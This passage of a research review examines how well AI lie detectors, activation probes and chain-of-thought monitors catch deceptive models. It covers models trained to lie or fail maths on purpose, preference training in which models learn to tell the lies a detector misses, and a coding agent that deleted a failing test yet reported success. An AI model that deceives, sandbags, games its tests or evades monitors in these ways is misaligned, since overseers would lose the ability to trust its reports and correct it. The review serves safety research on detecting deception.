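A model that makes a false statement is lying only if it believes otherwise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes several ways researchers can mistake other behaviour for deception. Training may have given the model a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. The model may be playing a part it takes to be fiction. Or the prompt may have changed what it believes. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, the researchers found it very hard to talk the model out of that identity, although it dropped more far-fetched roles as soon as they asked.

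More capable models may be more likely to treat honesty tests as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the prompts in a widely used honesty test looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger, newer models generally answered that they did not, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. If capable models treat such tests as fiction, a high detection rate on their prompted lies is only weak evidence that their lies in real use would be detected.

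Cooney and colleagues checked their model organisms' beliefs in two ways. They kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, for example by stating that the user was female just before the model denied knowing the user's gender. Training had included such reasoning, so the model might have been repeating it. They therefore also looked for the belief in tasks unlike those in training.

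One task was to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the organisms built on the older Qwen model acted on the belief 60% of the time, and those built on the newer one 78%. Rates below 100% are expected, since a model can often answer such questions without using the belief. The organisms that fail at maths on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, including one disguised as an interview puzzle.

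Most earlier model organisms lack this kind of support. A survey of seven families found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Many of the organisms used Llama 3.3 70B, which reports its own behaviour unreliably. Without any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models.

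Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is circular. To show that a statement is a lie, they must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose. Here that method was reading the model's reasoning, which is also how the judge works.

Suppose a model's reasoning reveals half of its lies, and a judge catches 80% of those and none of the rest. The true detection rate is 40%, but a test that includes only the revealed lies would give 80%. If more capable models learn to leave their hidden beliefs out of their reasoning, the measured rate could stay at 80% while the true rate falls.

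Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance it believes it has a particular dangerous goal. They think detectors may still be useful alongside other tools in an audit.

### A corrected detection rate

Calibration errors can matter as much as labelling errors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the published results only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code.

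The published method averages the probe's score over the tokens in an answer and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. The two thresholds can differ considerably, partly because long answers contribute more tokens to the pool. With the calculation corrected, the true positive rate on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The old threshold must have been too low, so it also flagged more than 1% of honest answers.

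At an actual false positive rate of 1%, a penalty of about 4% of the gain from lying is enough to deter lies if a probe catches 96% of them. If the probe catches 73.2%, the penalty must be 37% of the gain, about nine times as much. Either penalty would be easy to impose, but these figures apply to lies that models were prompted to tell.

### Hidden knowledge in models that tell no lie

Ashok and colleagues studied the case where an auditor suspects that a model is hiding something but doesn't know what. They made models conceal their knowledge of one topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user supplied a password. They prompted some models to do this and gave others further training to do it. The concealing models and unmodified ones then wrote short stories on unrelated themes, and a classifier with a billion parameters learned to identify which stories came from the concealing models.

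With models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was right about 98% of the time for the retrained models and 63% for the prompted ones. Retraining had made the models' stories less fluent and more repetitive, with an average of 228 distinct three-word sequences compared with 314 in the prompted models' stories.

Ten computer science students tried the same task after studying labelled examples. They were right 64% of the time about the prompted model and 70% about the retrained one. Each figure comes from only 100 judgements, so the difference could be due to chance. The students rarely agreed about which stories were suspicious, especially for the prompted model.

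Collecting many stories can give an auditor a more reliable verdict when the classifier is right 63% or 64% of the time, but not when it is right only 50% of the time. If the classifier correctly classifies 63% of stories from honest and concealing models alike, and its errors are independent, a majority verdict over 25 stories will be right about 90% of the time.

The classifiers dropped to 50% on prompted versions of Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though they were trained on stories from the model being tested. Larger classifiers did not help. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models, so the claim that detection fails above 70 billion parameters is partly an assumption. A comparison of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters is better evidence. Prompted concealment became harder to detect as the models grew, while concealment through retraining was easy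 to detect at every size.

The result for the largest models is less certain than it looks, because the classifiers labeled every story the same way. They may have failed to learn from the examples for some other reason, and a different method might have found a difference.

The main experiment measured whether an order to keep quiet about one topic spills over into writing about others. None of the models told a lie in it. Nobody asked them about athletes or wars, and a made-up story is not a false claim. A larger model probably follows such an order more precisely, so there would be less spillover to find.

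### Why the two studies disagree

Access to the model's internals can explain at most part of the difference between the two studies' results. Ashok and colleagues' classifier used only finished text, whereas two of the detectors in the other study used activations. But that study's chain-of-thought judge used only text and its unrelated-questions classifier used only answer probabilities, and both improved with capability.

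It matters more that Cooney and colleagues' detectors had a lie to work from. The judge and the Apollo probe examined the lie itself, and the other two examined what the model did right after it. When Ashok and colleagues used the unrelated yes-or-no questions on models that had not just lied, the method wrongly flagged an unmodified Llama 3 70B as hiding something.

Detection also depends on how the researchers produced the concealment, though the two studies seem to show opposite effects. Training made concealment easy to detect in Ashok and colleagues' study but made lies hard to detect in Cooney and colleagues' study. The kind of training probably explains the difference. Ashok and colleagues' retraining degraded the models' prose, which made the concealment noticeable, while Cooney and colleagues trained a model on its own lightly edited answers, which probably disturbed its writing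 much less. The prompts also differed. One study told the model to lie in its next answer, and the other gave it an order unrelated to the story.

So the two results are compatible, because they apply to different overseers. An overseer who asks an AI about what it is hiding forces it to confess, refuse or lie, and a lie gives the detectors something to find. An overseer who doesn't know what to ask has to rely on stray traces elsewhere, which seem to fade as models grow. In the three-factor formula for p, a good detector raises the chance that a check finds a lie, but the overseer must still check the right statements.

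### The argument for reading the model's own state

When the lie detector is a language model reading text, how well it detects lies depends on how capable it is. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that larger models were generally better at detecting lies, though not every increase in size helped. Training models specifically to detect lies helped little with unfamiliar kinds of lie, and larger models without that training often did better on them. An overseer who relies on such models will need more capable ones as the AI being overseen improves, and will have to trust them.

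White-box detectors, which have access to a model's internals, may not need to grow more capable as models do. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a model can't deceive strategically without keeping track of the truth and the fact that it is departing from the truth, so its activations must contain a record of both. Because the model has already worked out what is true, a probe only has to read that record. A simple probe also has no goals, so a model can't persuade it or conspire with it.

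The team built two models to show what can go wrong without such access. One judged the safety of other models' answers accurately but always approved its own when they helped with bioweapons, although its answers were not labeled as its own. The other wrote a program that worked only for the single test case it had seen, and added a bogus justification. A small monitor accepted this program despite an explicit warning to look for that trick.

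The best evidence for the argument comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and others at the same organisation. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model's final statement contradicted what it had reason to believe. Their strongest probes read several layers and many tokens at once. One test used a model that steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies having any hidden goal. It has no such goal with free-tier customers, so the same denial is true for them.

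At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the lies told to business customers but flagged only 2% of the matching denials on the free tier. An overseer reading only the denials could not have told the two groups apart.

These probes also did better on larger models, including in a test where no prompt asked for a falsehood. The test used politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China sometimes answer truthfully and sometimes answer by repeating official positions. AUROCs for detecting the false answers were between 0.61 and 0.80 in a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, and at least 0.98 in models with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters.

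This comes closest to testing how model size affects the detection of falsehoods that come from ordinary training, and detection did not get worse with size. But the researchers set aside more than 80% of the answers as neither clearly true nor clearly false. Also, a model that sometimes answered truthfully may still have believed its false answers.

On seven of the organisms built by Cooney and colleagues, the new probes reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The new design accounted for about half of the improvement or more. The conversations in that test included the organisms' written reasoning. When the researchers removed it and added a follow-up question about whether the answer was truthful, the median AUROC across eight organisms was 0.91, but the probe missed most of the lies at a strict threshold. The table gives the share of lies caught at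 a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, and the penalty needed to deter lying.

| Organism | Lies caught | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 94% | 0.07 |
| Median of eight organisms | 40% | 1.6 |
| Failing at maths on purpose | 5% | 32 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and measured the probability that it would say no. This caught a median of 39% of the lies, almost as many as the probe caught. At least in these models, the probe's access to the internals added little.

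The researchers suspect that the model organism that fails at maths doesn't always believe it has a hidden goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the model getting a maths question wrong. A probe can only be as accurate as the model's current belief about itself, so interviewing a model that deceives only in certain situations may reveal nothing.

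All the organisms in both studies have 27 billion parameters, so no one has yet measured whether lies like theirs become easier or harder to detect in larger models. Cooney and colleagues also did not train their organisms to evade the detectors, which would be a harder test.

### Probes that detect something else

The strongest evidence against relying on probes comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 72,863 responses from four open models, divided into seven sets. In one set, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself. In others, it hides an insider trade or denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed near chance on most of the sets.

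Moustafa and colleagues found that the activations contain a usable signal. On four of the sets, probes trained on other data had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on half of a set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. That figure is optimistic, since such a probe can exploit any quirk of the set, but it suggests that the other probes failed because they didn't transfer from one kind of lie to another. An overseer faces the same problem with a kind of lie that nobody has caught before.

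*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on the denials of hazardous knowledge, meaning it scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in about 88% of pairs. Almost all the lies in this set are claims not to know, so a detector can appear to succeed by recognising the wording. To rule this out, the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

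The researchers built their main detectors by having a model play deceptive and honest characters and comparing its activations. On the identical sentences, these detectors did no better than random directions in two of the four models. A detector designed to track what the model knows did better. The researchers took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and measured the difference in activations. This separated the lies from the honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

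When the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each set, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of any model's lies across the benchmark.

Some of these failures may be due to mislabelled responses. In one dataset, models under pressure pick a wrong answer to a hazardous question. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the responses labelled as lies. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of the same test on Google's Gemma model, which often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately. A probe could reasonably classify such a response as honest.

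Smith and colleagues also question whether there must be a general signal of deception. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without any internal feature that represents them, because each one results from its search for good moves. If a model's deceptions arose from its planning in a similar way, a probe might find nothing common to all of them. The FAR.AI argument shows that a strategic liar needs to represent the truth, but not that it represents every lie in the same way.

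A probe also needs labelled examples, which overseers may struggle to provide when the AI is more capable than they are. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in training by using statements that contradict a fact given earlier in the conversation, which anyone can verify. But to test the probe on hidden beliefs, they still needed models whose beliefs someone had established. Researchers usually do this by asking the model when it has no reason to lie, reading its reasoning, or watching it act on the belief. If a capable AI kept up the same lie in all three, researchers would label it honest in the test data, and a probe that flagged the lie would appear to be wrong.

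## Training a model with a lie detector in the loop

If a lie detector's flags affect the scores an AI receives in training, the researchers set the penalty for lying and can put a number on the expected penalty. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether such training makes models honest or just better at evading the detector. They found both results, depending on how many lies the detector caught and how they trained the model.

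### How the detector changes the rewards

Cundy and Gleave, of FAR.AI, started from the problem that graders reward false answers they don't recognise as false. Expert graders would recognise more of them, but paying them to read every answer would cost too much. Cundy and Gleave propose using an activation probe to choose which answers the expert reads.

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains some facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They call an answer deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the conversation. In one example, the AI runs an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault and the deceptive one denies it. Deception in this sense is close to lying, because the model has been given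 the facts, but Cundy and Gleave did not check what the model believed.

The researchers trained the probe on 5% of the examples and used it to score the answers in most of the rest. Two simple rules stood in for human graders. Answers the probe flagged went to a reliable grader, which identified lies and penalised them, while unflagged answers went to a cheap grader, which scored lies above truthful answers. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a lie the probe missed earned 2, and a lie it flagged earned −1.

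The rewards determined which answer in each pair the simulated graders preferred. The chance that they preferred the lie was

e^(reward for the lie) / [e^(reward for the lie) + e^(reward for the truth)],

which comes to 73% for a lie that passed and 12% for a caught one. (The paper prints 5% for the second figure, but *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the work, agrees with the formula.) The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained to predict these preferences, so the detector affected the AI only through them.

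The method is attractive because it saves expert time. Suppose 12,000 of 120,000 answers are lies, and the detector flags 80% of lies and 5% of honest answers. The expert reads the 15,000 flagged answers, plus about 3,000 beforehand to find examples for training the detector. Reading 18,000 answers chosen at random would catch only 15% of the lies. False alarms waste the expert's time but do not penalise the AI, because the expert clears the honest answers.

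### Where lying should stop paying

Let t again be the true positive rate, the share of lies that the detector flags. A lie earns −1 with probability t and 2 otherwise, so its average reward is

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

The truth always earns 1, so lying earns more on average only when 2 − 3t is greater than 1, or when t is below one third. The break-even formula gives the same answer, because a successful lie gains 1 over the truth and a caught lie loses 2, and 1/(1 + 2) is one third. Using the graders' preferences instead of the rewards raises the break-even point slightly, to 38%.

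In the main experiments, which used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers when t was below about 75%. By contrast, an AI that faced a fixed chance of being caught should turn honest once a detector catches a little over a third of its lies.

| Share t of lies the detector flagged | Average reward for a lie (the truth earns 1) | Answers that were lies after training |
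|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.95 | About 85% |
| 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| 60% to 70% | 0.20 to −0.10 | Over 85% |
| 95% | −0.85 | 8% |

When the detector catches 35% of lies, lying and honesty bring almost equal rewards, so frequent lying is not surprising. At 70%, the average reward for a lie is 1.1 lower than for the truth, but the models still lied most of the time. The turning point is approximate, and different parts of the paper put it at 60%, 70% and 75%.

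### Average detection and the lies a model chooses

The calculation fails because t is an average over the lies in the dataset, which other AI models wrote, and the model in training can tell different lies.

Suppose the dataset contains ten equally common kinds of lie, and the detector always catches seven of them and always misses three. Then t is 70%. A model that told all ten kinds equally often would earn an average of −0.1 per lie, but one that told only the three missed kinds would earn 2 per lie, twice the reward for honesty.

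As with Wen and colleagues' human graders, this can happen without the model planning to evade the detector. In the main experiments, the model wrote eight answers to each question, the reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The kinds of lies that the detector misses tended to score best, so they gradually replaced both truthful answers and the lies that it catches.

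The break-even formula should therefore use the detection rate for the lies the AI actually tells. With these rewards, honesty maximizes the AI's expected reward only if the detector catches even the least detectable lie more than a third of the time, which a high average detection rate doesn't guarantee.

The results fit this explanation. When Cundy and Gleave tested the trained models with the same detector and threshold they had used in training, the detector missed almost all the models' lies. It still caught as many of the dataset's lies as before, so an overseer who retested it on the dataset would have noticed nothing wrong.

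The probe read the original model's activations as it processed each finished answer, so the trained model could not evade detection by changing its own activations. It had to produce answers that the probe would classify as honest. Cundy and Gleave found that the probe mostly responded to whether an answer was true, but also relied to some extent on phrasing.

In the model trained against a detector with a t of 57%, training lowered the lies' scores just far enough to pass. Almost all the lies scored below the threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

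### Why a more sensitive detector still worked

By this reasoning, models should have lied even when the detector caught 95% of lies, because the lies it missed still earned a reward of 2. But one model trained with such a detector lied in only 8% of its answers.

Cundy and Gleave's main explanation is that the reward model had too few examples of missed lies to learn from. Of the roughly 58,500 pairs available for this stage, about 17,550 contain a lie that the detector missed at a t of 70%, about 2,900 at 95%, and under 600 at 99%. A reward model that has seen few missed lies tends to treat every lie as one that will be caught, so it doesn't reward the AI for finding lies that the detector would miss.

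To test this, they built a second reward model that learned from the true rewards instead of the graders' preferences. It recognised about 55% of missed lies when t was 70% and about 35% when t was 88%. But over the same range, the share of the AI's answers that were lies fell much more steeply, from about 90% to about 25%, so the shortage of examples may not be the whole explanation.

The AI was also harder to keep honest with the second, better reward model. In this comparison, it became mostly honest only once t passed about 75%, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model.

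At high values of t, lying was still the best strategy, and the models were honest because they hadn't found it during training. A more capable model generally needs fewer examples to learn a pattern, so the same detector might not be good enough to keep it honest. Cundy and Gleave raise this worry, but their tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

### Exploration and drift

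Two other choices made a large difference. One was whether the model could explore, that is, learn from its own new answers rather than only from existing ones.

The exploratory method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model repeatedly generates eight answers and learns from their scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead shows the model existing pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Under DPO, models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers when the detector caught a share of lies that Cundy and Gleave considered realistic. A model trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its answers. With much weaker detectors, the rate never exceeded 65%.

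DPO trains a model on one lie and one truthful answer to each question, which doesn't show whether a different lie would have done better. The model can still learn how often graders prefer lies in general. A model that lied at that rate would lie in 12% of its answers when t is 100%, 24% when t is 80% and 73% when t is zero. The DPO models' lying rose gradually as t fell, roughly in line with these rates.

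Fixed answers are safer, then, but they have a cost. Exploratory methods usually produce better models, so developers have reason to use them.

The other choice was how strongly to penalise drift, the distance between the trained model and a reference copy from before the exploratory stage. The usual measure, called KL divergence, is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities separate. Training then maximises

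reward − β × drift,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At a t of about 68%, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut lying from a peak of 95% to about 25%. With very weak penalties the answers also became repetitive. At a t of about 90%, β made much less difference.

By a standard result, the best policy under this formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A missed lie gets a reward 1 higher than the truth, so training multiplies the odds of a missed lie, relative to the truth, by e^(1/β), which grows quickly as β shrinks.

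| Strength β of the drift penalty | Factor by which the odds of a missed lie rise | Missed lies per 100 truthful answers, if the reference model tells 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 148 |
| 0.1 | About 22,000 | About 22,000 |

These figures assume that the reward model scores every missed lie correctly and that training reaches the best policy, so real models should lie less than this. Cundy and Gleave used a β of 0.1 in most of their experiments. By this calculation, that value gives almost no protection once the reward model has learned which lies the detector misses.

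The drift penalty has the same role as the effort of avoiding detection in Malik's model of offenders. Training favors a lie that evades the detector only if the extra reward exceeds the penalty for learning to tell it. If the reference model already tells such lies fairly often, the penalty is small and barely discourages them. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower values of β, the penalty's weight, so newer training may lack this safeguard.

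### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the exploratory experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The same β allows different amounts of drift in models of different sizes, so they adjusted β continuously during training to keep the drift equal across models.

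It was unclear in advance whether larger models would help. Activations in a larger model separate honest answers from deceptive ones more clearly, so a probe should catch more lies for the same number of false alarms. But a larger reward model should need fewer examples to learn which lies the graders miss, and a larger AI should be better at exploiting what the reward model has learned.

On balance, larger models had a lower undetected deception rate, which is the share of all answers that are deceptive and pass the detector. At a t of 99%, the rate fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The decline was statistically robust for Llama when t was at least 80%. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99%, but the researchers found no significant trend at 70% or below.

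Even 14% is high for a detector that catches 99% of the lies in the dataset. The researchers measured undetected deception at a fixed threshold, which caught about 80% of the dataset's lies in the 2025 experiments. At that rate, a model that told the same kinds of lies in every answer would get about 20% of them past the detector. The smallest model's 34% suggests that its lies after training were harder to catch than those in the dataset.

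The researchers then looked for the cause of the decline. As they had feared, larger reward models were more likely to score a missed lie above an honest answer when t was 80% or less. Because the researchers had set the threshold to give the same t at every size, better probes reduced false alarms but did not directly offset this effect.

Larger models were less deceptive before the exploratory stage began, which offset this effect. The drift penalty keeps a model close to where it started, so a model that starts out honest ends up more honest after training. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's rate of undetected deception and the reward model's preference for missed lies had effects of similar size in most experiments.

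This makes the result less reassuring about the capability gap. The AI judge counted about 80% of answers from the smallest original models as deceptive, against less than 20% for the largest, partly because small models invent details. Some of the fall from 34% to 14% may therefore reflect fewer mistakes rather than better oversight. A very capable model that was already inclined to deceive would start out more deceptive, and the drift penalty would then help to keep it that way.

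The largest model also had only one training run at each setting, and each evaluation used 200 questions.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

In their main experiments, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained the detector on examples from the same dataset as the model. A developer often will not have labelled lies of the right kind, so the researchers also tried detectors trained on other data. One source was MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which a prompt pressures the model to say something false. The other was a set of 612 plain statements, half true and half false.

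At the same t, models trained with these detectors deceived about as often as before. The false positive rate changed far more, according to FAR.AI's summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The table gives the rates at a t of 90%, and its last column assumes that 1% of answers are lies.

| Model | Data used to train the detector | Honest answers flagged | Answers the expert must read, per 1,000 |
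|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same dataset | 0.3% | 12 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 46 |
| Llama | Plain statements | 14% | 148 |
| Qwen | Same dataset | 1.9% | 28 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 435 to 672 |

In every row, only nine of those answers are lies. For Qwen, the expert would have to read about half of all the answers, which removes the reason for having a detector.

Training the detector on text by other AI models can do similar damage. At high values of t, a detector trained this way flagged more than half of the honest answers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave in its own style.

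A cheaper version of the method does without the expert and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. False alarms then penalise honesty. If f is the false positive rate, the truth earns 1 − 2f on average, and lying pays while

t < (1 + 2f)/3.

If the detector flags half of honest answers (f = 50%), the break-even value of t, the share of lies it flags, rises from 33% to 67%. The researchers tested almost this case, with a detector that flagged 99% of lies and roughly half of honest answers, and found no more undetected deception than when an expert reviewed the flags. That fits the formula, since 99% is well above 67%. Cundy and Gleave had seen lying increase when false alarms became common in this version, but the later experiments did not reproduce that increase.

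To hold t at 90%, an overseer needs a supply of known lies to set the threshold. Without that supply, the overseer would more likely fix the false positive rate, and an unfamiliar kind of lie would then lower t. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, shows how sharply t can drop. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979 at recognising runs where an agent had falsified something. It caught 56.8% of those runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral steps, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

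Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a lie would earn 0.30 on average at the looser limit on false alarms and 1.43 at the stricter one. At the stricter limit, lying would be more rewarding than honesty even for a model that could not choose which lies to tell. At the looser limit, lying would be less rewarding on average, but the 56.8% detection rate is well within the range where exploratory training produced evasion.

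Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that detection was even worse for spontaneous deception. A detector flagged only 9% of the deceptive answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter one. At those rates, the expected reward for a lie is 1.73 for the smaller model and 1.94 for the larger. The researchers do not think this proves that the detector is broken, because many of the answers were only subtly misleading, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful version did. Still, a model learning from its own answers would start with lies like these.

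A detector can also become unreliable because the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes that developers keep unchanged while updating the model. Harmless updates shifted the false positive rate at a fixed threshold but hardly changed the AUROC, so checking the AUROC missed most of the failures. Re-estimating the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. A lie detector with a fixed threshold could fail in the same way, though these probes were not lie detectors.

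### Limits of the setting

In both FAR.AI papers, a grader could identify the deception by reading the conversation, and the researchers expect that a monitor reading the text would do better than a probe. Probes should be most useful when the AI knows something that its overseer does not, but neither paper tested this.

The training data were also unusual because each pair set a truthful answer against a deceptive one, so half of all answers were lies. In ordinary training data, most pairs would contain two honest answers of different quality. A reward model would then be trained on fewer lies that the detector missed, which might make evasion harder to learn. But the developer would also have fewer lies for training the detector.

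Neither paper covers models that write out their reasoning before answering, or training that rewards verifiably correct results, which is replacing preference training in many labs. The models in both papers are also far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

The measured rate of deception depends on the AI judge. The 2025 paper's judge had to label every answer truthful or deceptive. The 2026 paper's judge could also label an answer ambiguous, and it was instructed to count misleading omissions as deception. The researchers applied both judges to 200 answers from each of three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The newer judge labeled 30% of the original model's answers deceptive, and the older judge labeled 23.5%. The rates were 47% and 39% for the reference copy used in training with a t of 70%, and 74% and 57.5% for the fully trained model.

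The gap between the judges grew from 6.5 percentage points for the original model to 16.5 for the trained one. The judges disagreed on 33 of the trained model's answers, and a person who read those answers called 28 of them deceptive. Training had apparently increased the number of answers that mislead without plainly contradicting the facts. The speaker in Min and Ederer's model can do harm in the same way, without telling a lie. An overseer who counted only outright lies would have missed part of the change.

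### Rewarding the detector's score directly

In the FAR.AI experiments, the detector influenced preferences, but the AI never received the detector's score as a reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes training in which probes directly score a model's attempts to retract or correct its own invented claims. The probes imitate a much more expensive fact-checking process, so their scores are cheap enough to use as the reward for every attempt. An invented claim is an error and not necessarily a lie, but the same selection applies to any claim that the probe misjudges.

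Rewarding a model directly for lower detector scores gives it a clearer signal about what the detector misses. Gupta and Jenner showed in 2025 that models trained this way can learn to evade monitors of their internal state. In 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar problem with deception probes, but a strong enough drift penalty, or enough weight on the probe's score, prevented it. Penalising a model's written reasoning carries a related risk.

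Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of relevant lies, training on fixed answers rather than through exploration, and keeping a strong drift penalty. They also advise keeping at least one other monitor out of training. Training does not select lies for their ability to pass that monitor, so its detection rate is better evidence of how the model behaves. This evidence is imperfect because a lie that passes one detector may pass another with similar weaknesses, and a developer who keeps retraining until the second monitor stops raising alarms has made that monitor part of training too.

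## Reading a model's written reasoning

Many capable models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer another place to look for lies. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which a coding agent had to update a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but its summary for the user presented the update as complete. About 2% of 8,600 real sessions contained a severe case of overstated success.

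A reviewer only had to read one sentence of the reasoning to discover the deletion. Finding it in the finished code would have required comparing the old and new files and working out which changes were legitimate. Recognising a stated intention takes much less skill than finding its traces in the result, so an overseer may still catch a stronger model whose reasoning it can read.

Let v be the share of lies that the model's reasoning gives away, r the chance that the overseer recognises such a lie, and s the chance that it catches any other lie by other means. If the overseer checks everything and penalises every lie it finds, then

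p = vr + (1 − v)s.

A wider capability gap mainly lowers the overseer's chance of catching lies that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. If the reasoning never reveals a lie and that chance falls from 40% to 10%, the overall chance of catching a lie also falls from 40% to 10%. If the reasoning reveals 90% of lies and the overseer catches 90% of those, the same fall lowers the overall chance only from 85% to 82%. The overseer is well protected as long as the reasoning still reveals a high share of lies.

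Cooney and colleagues' chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on models trained to lie. That score is good evidence about r but not about v, because the researchers kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

### How researchers measure monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The reasoning has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it. Monitorability is a weaker condition than faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to reflect the computation that produced the answer. For example, if a model doing long multiplication leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that can fill in the step can still follow the rest.

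Guan and colleagues at OpenAI use three kinds of test. Intervention tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the addition influenced the answer. Process tests check whether the reasoning shows the steps needed to solve the problem. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can identify something researchers have established separately, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

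The usual score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The score's main attraction, as *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains, is that it separates how detectable misbehaviour is from how often the model misbehaves.

However, the score does not determine how large a penalty the overseer needs. A monitor that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of honest statements scores 0.64, and so does one that catches 64% of lies and never raises a false alarm. Under the condition that allows for false alarms, the penalty must be a third of the gain from lying with the first monitor and 56% of it with the second.

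Intervention tests can also overstate detection. Suppose a model gives a hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint then caused at least three quarters of the hinted answers in the second case. If the monitor flags 60% of all the hinted answers, the standard measure counts every flag as falling on an answer the hint caused, which gives a detection rate of 0.60/0.75, or 80%.

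*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this figure is an upper bound. If as many flags as possible fell on answers the model would have given without the hint, the monitor caught only 47% of the answers the hint caused. If false alarms are ignored, the smallest penalty that would deter the model is a quarter of its gain when the monitor catches 80% of these answers, and slightly more than the full gain when it catches 47%.

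Noise can also distort a monitor's score. In one OpenAI training run, a monitor seemed to get worse at recognising when the model was failing questions on purpose. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped doing so, and the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for signs of intent. They now use some of the model's answers to decide whether an intervention had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, the later part of the run had too few valid cases to calculate a score.

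### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A training run at Google shows how v can fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. A reward hack is not a lie, though a model that presents one as a proper solution may be lying.

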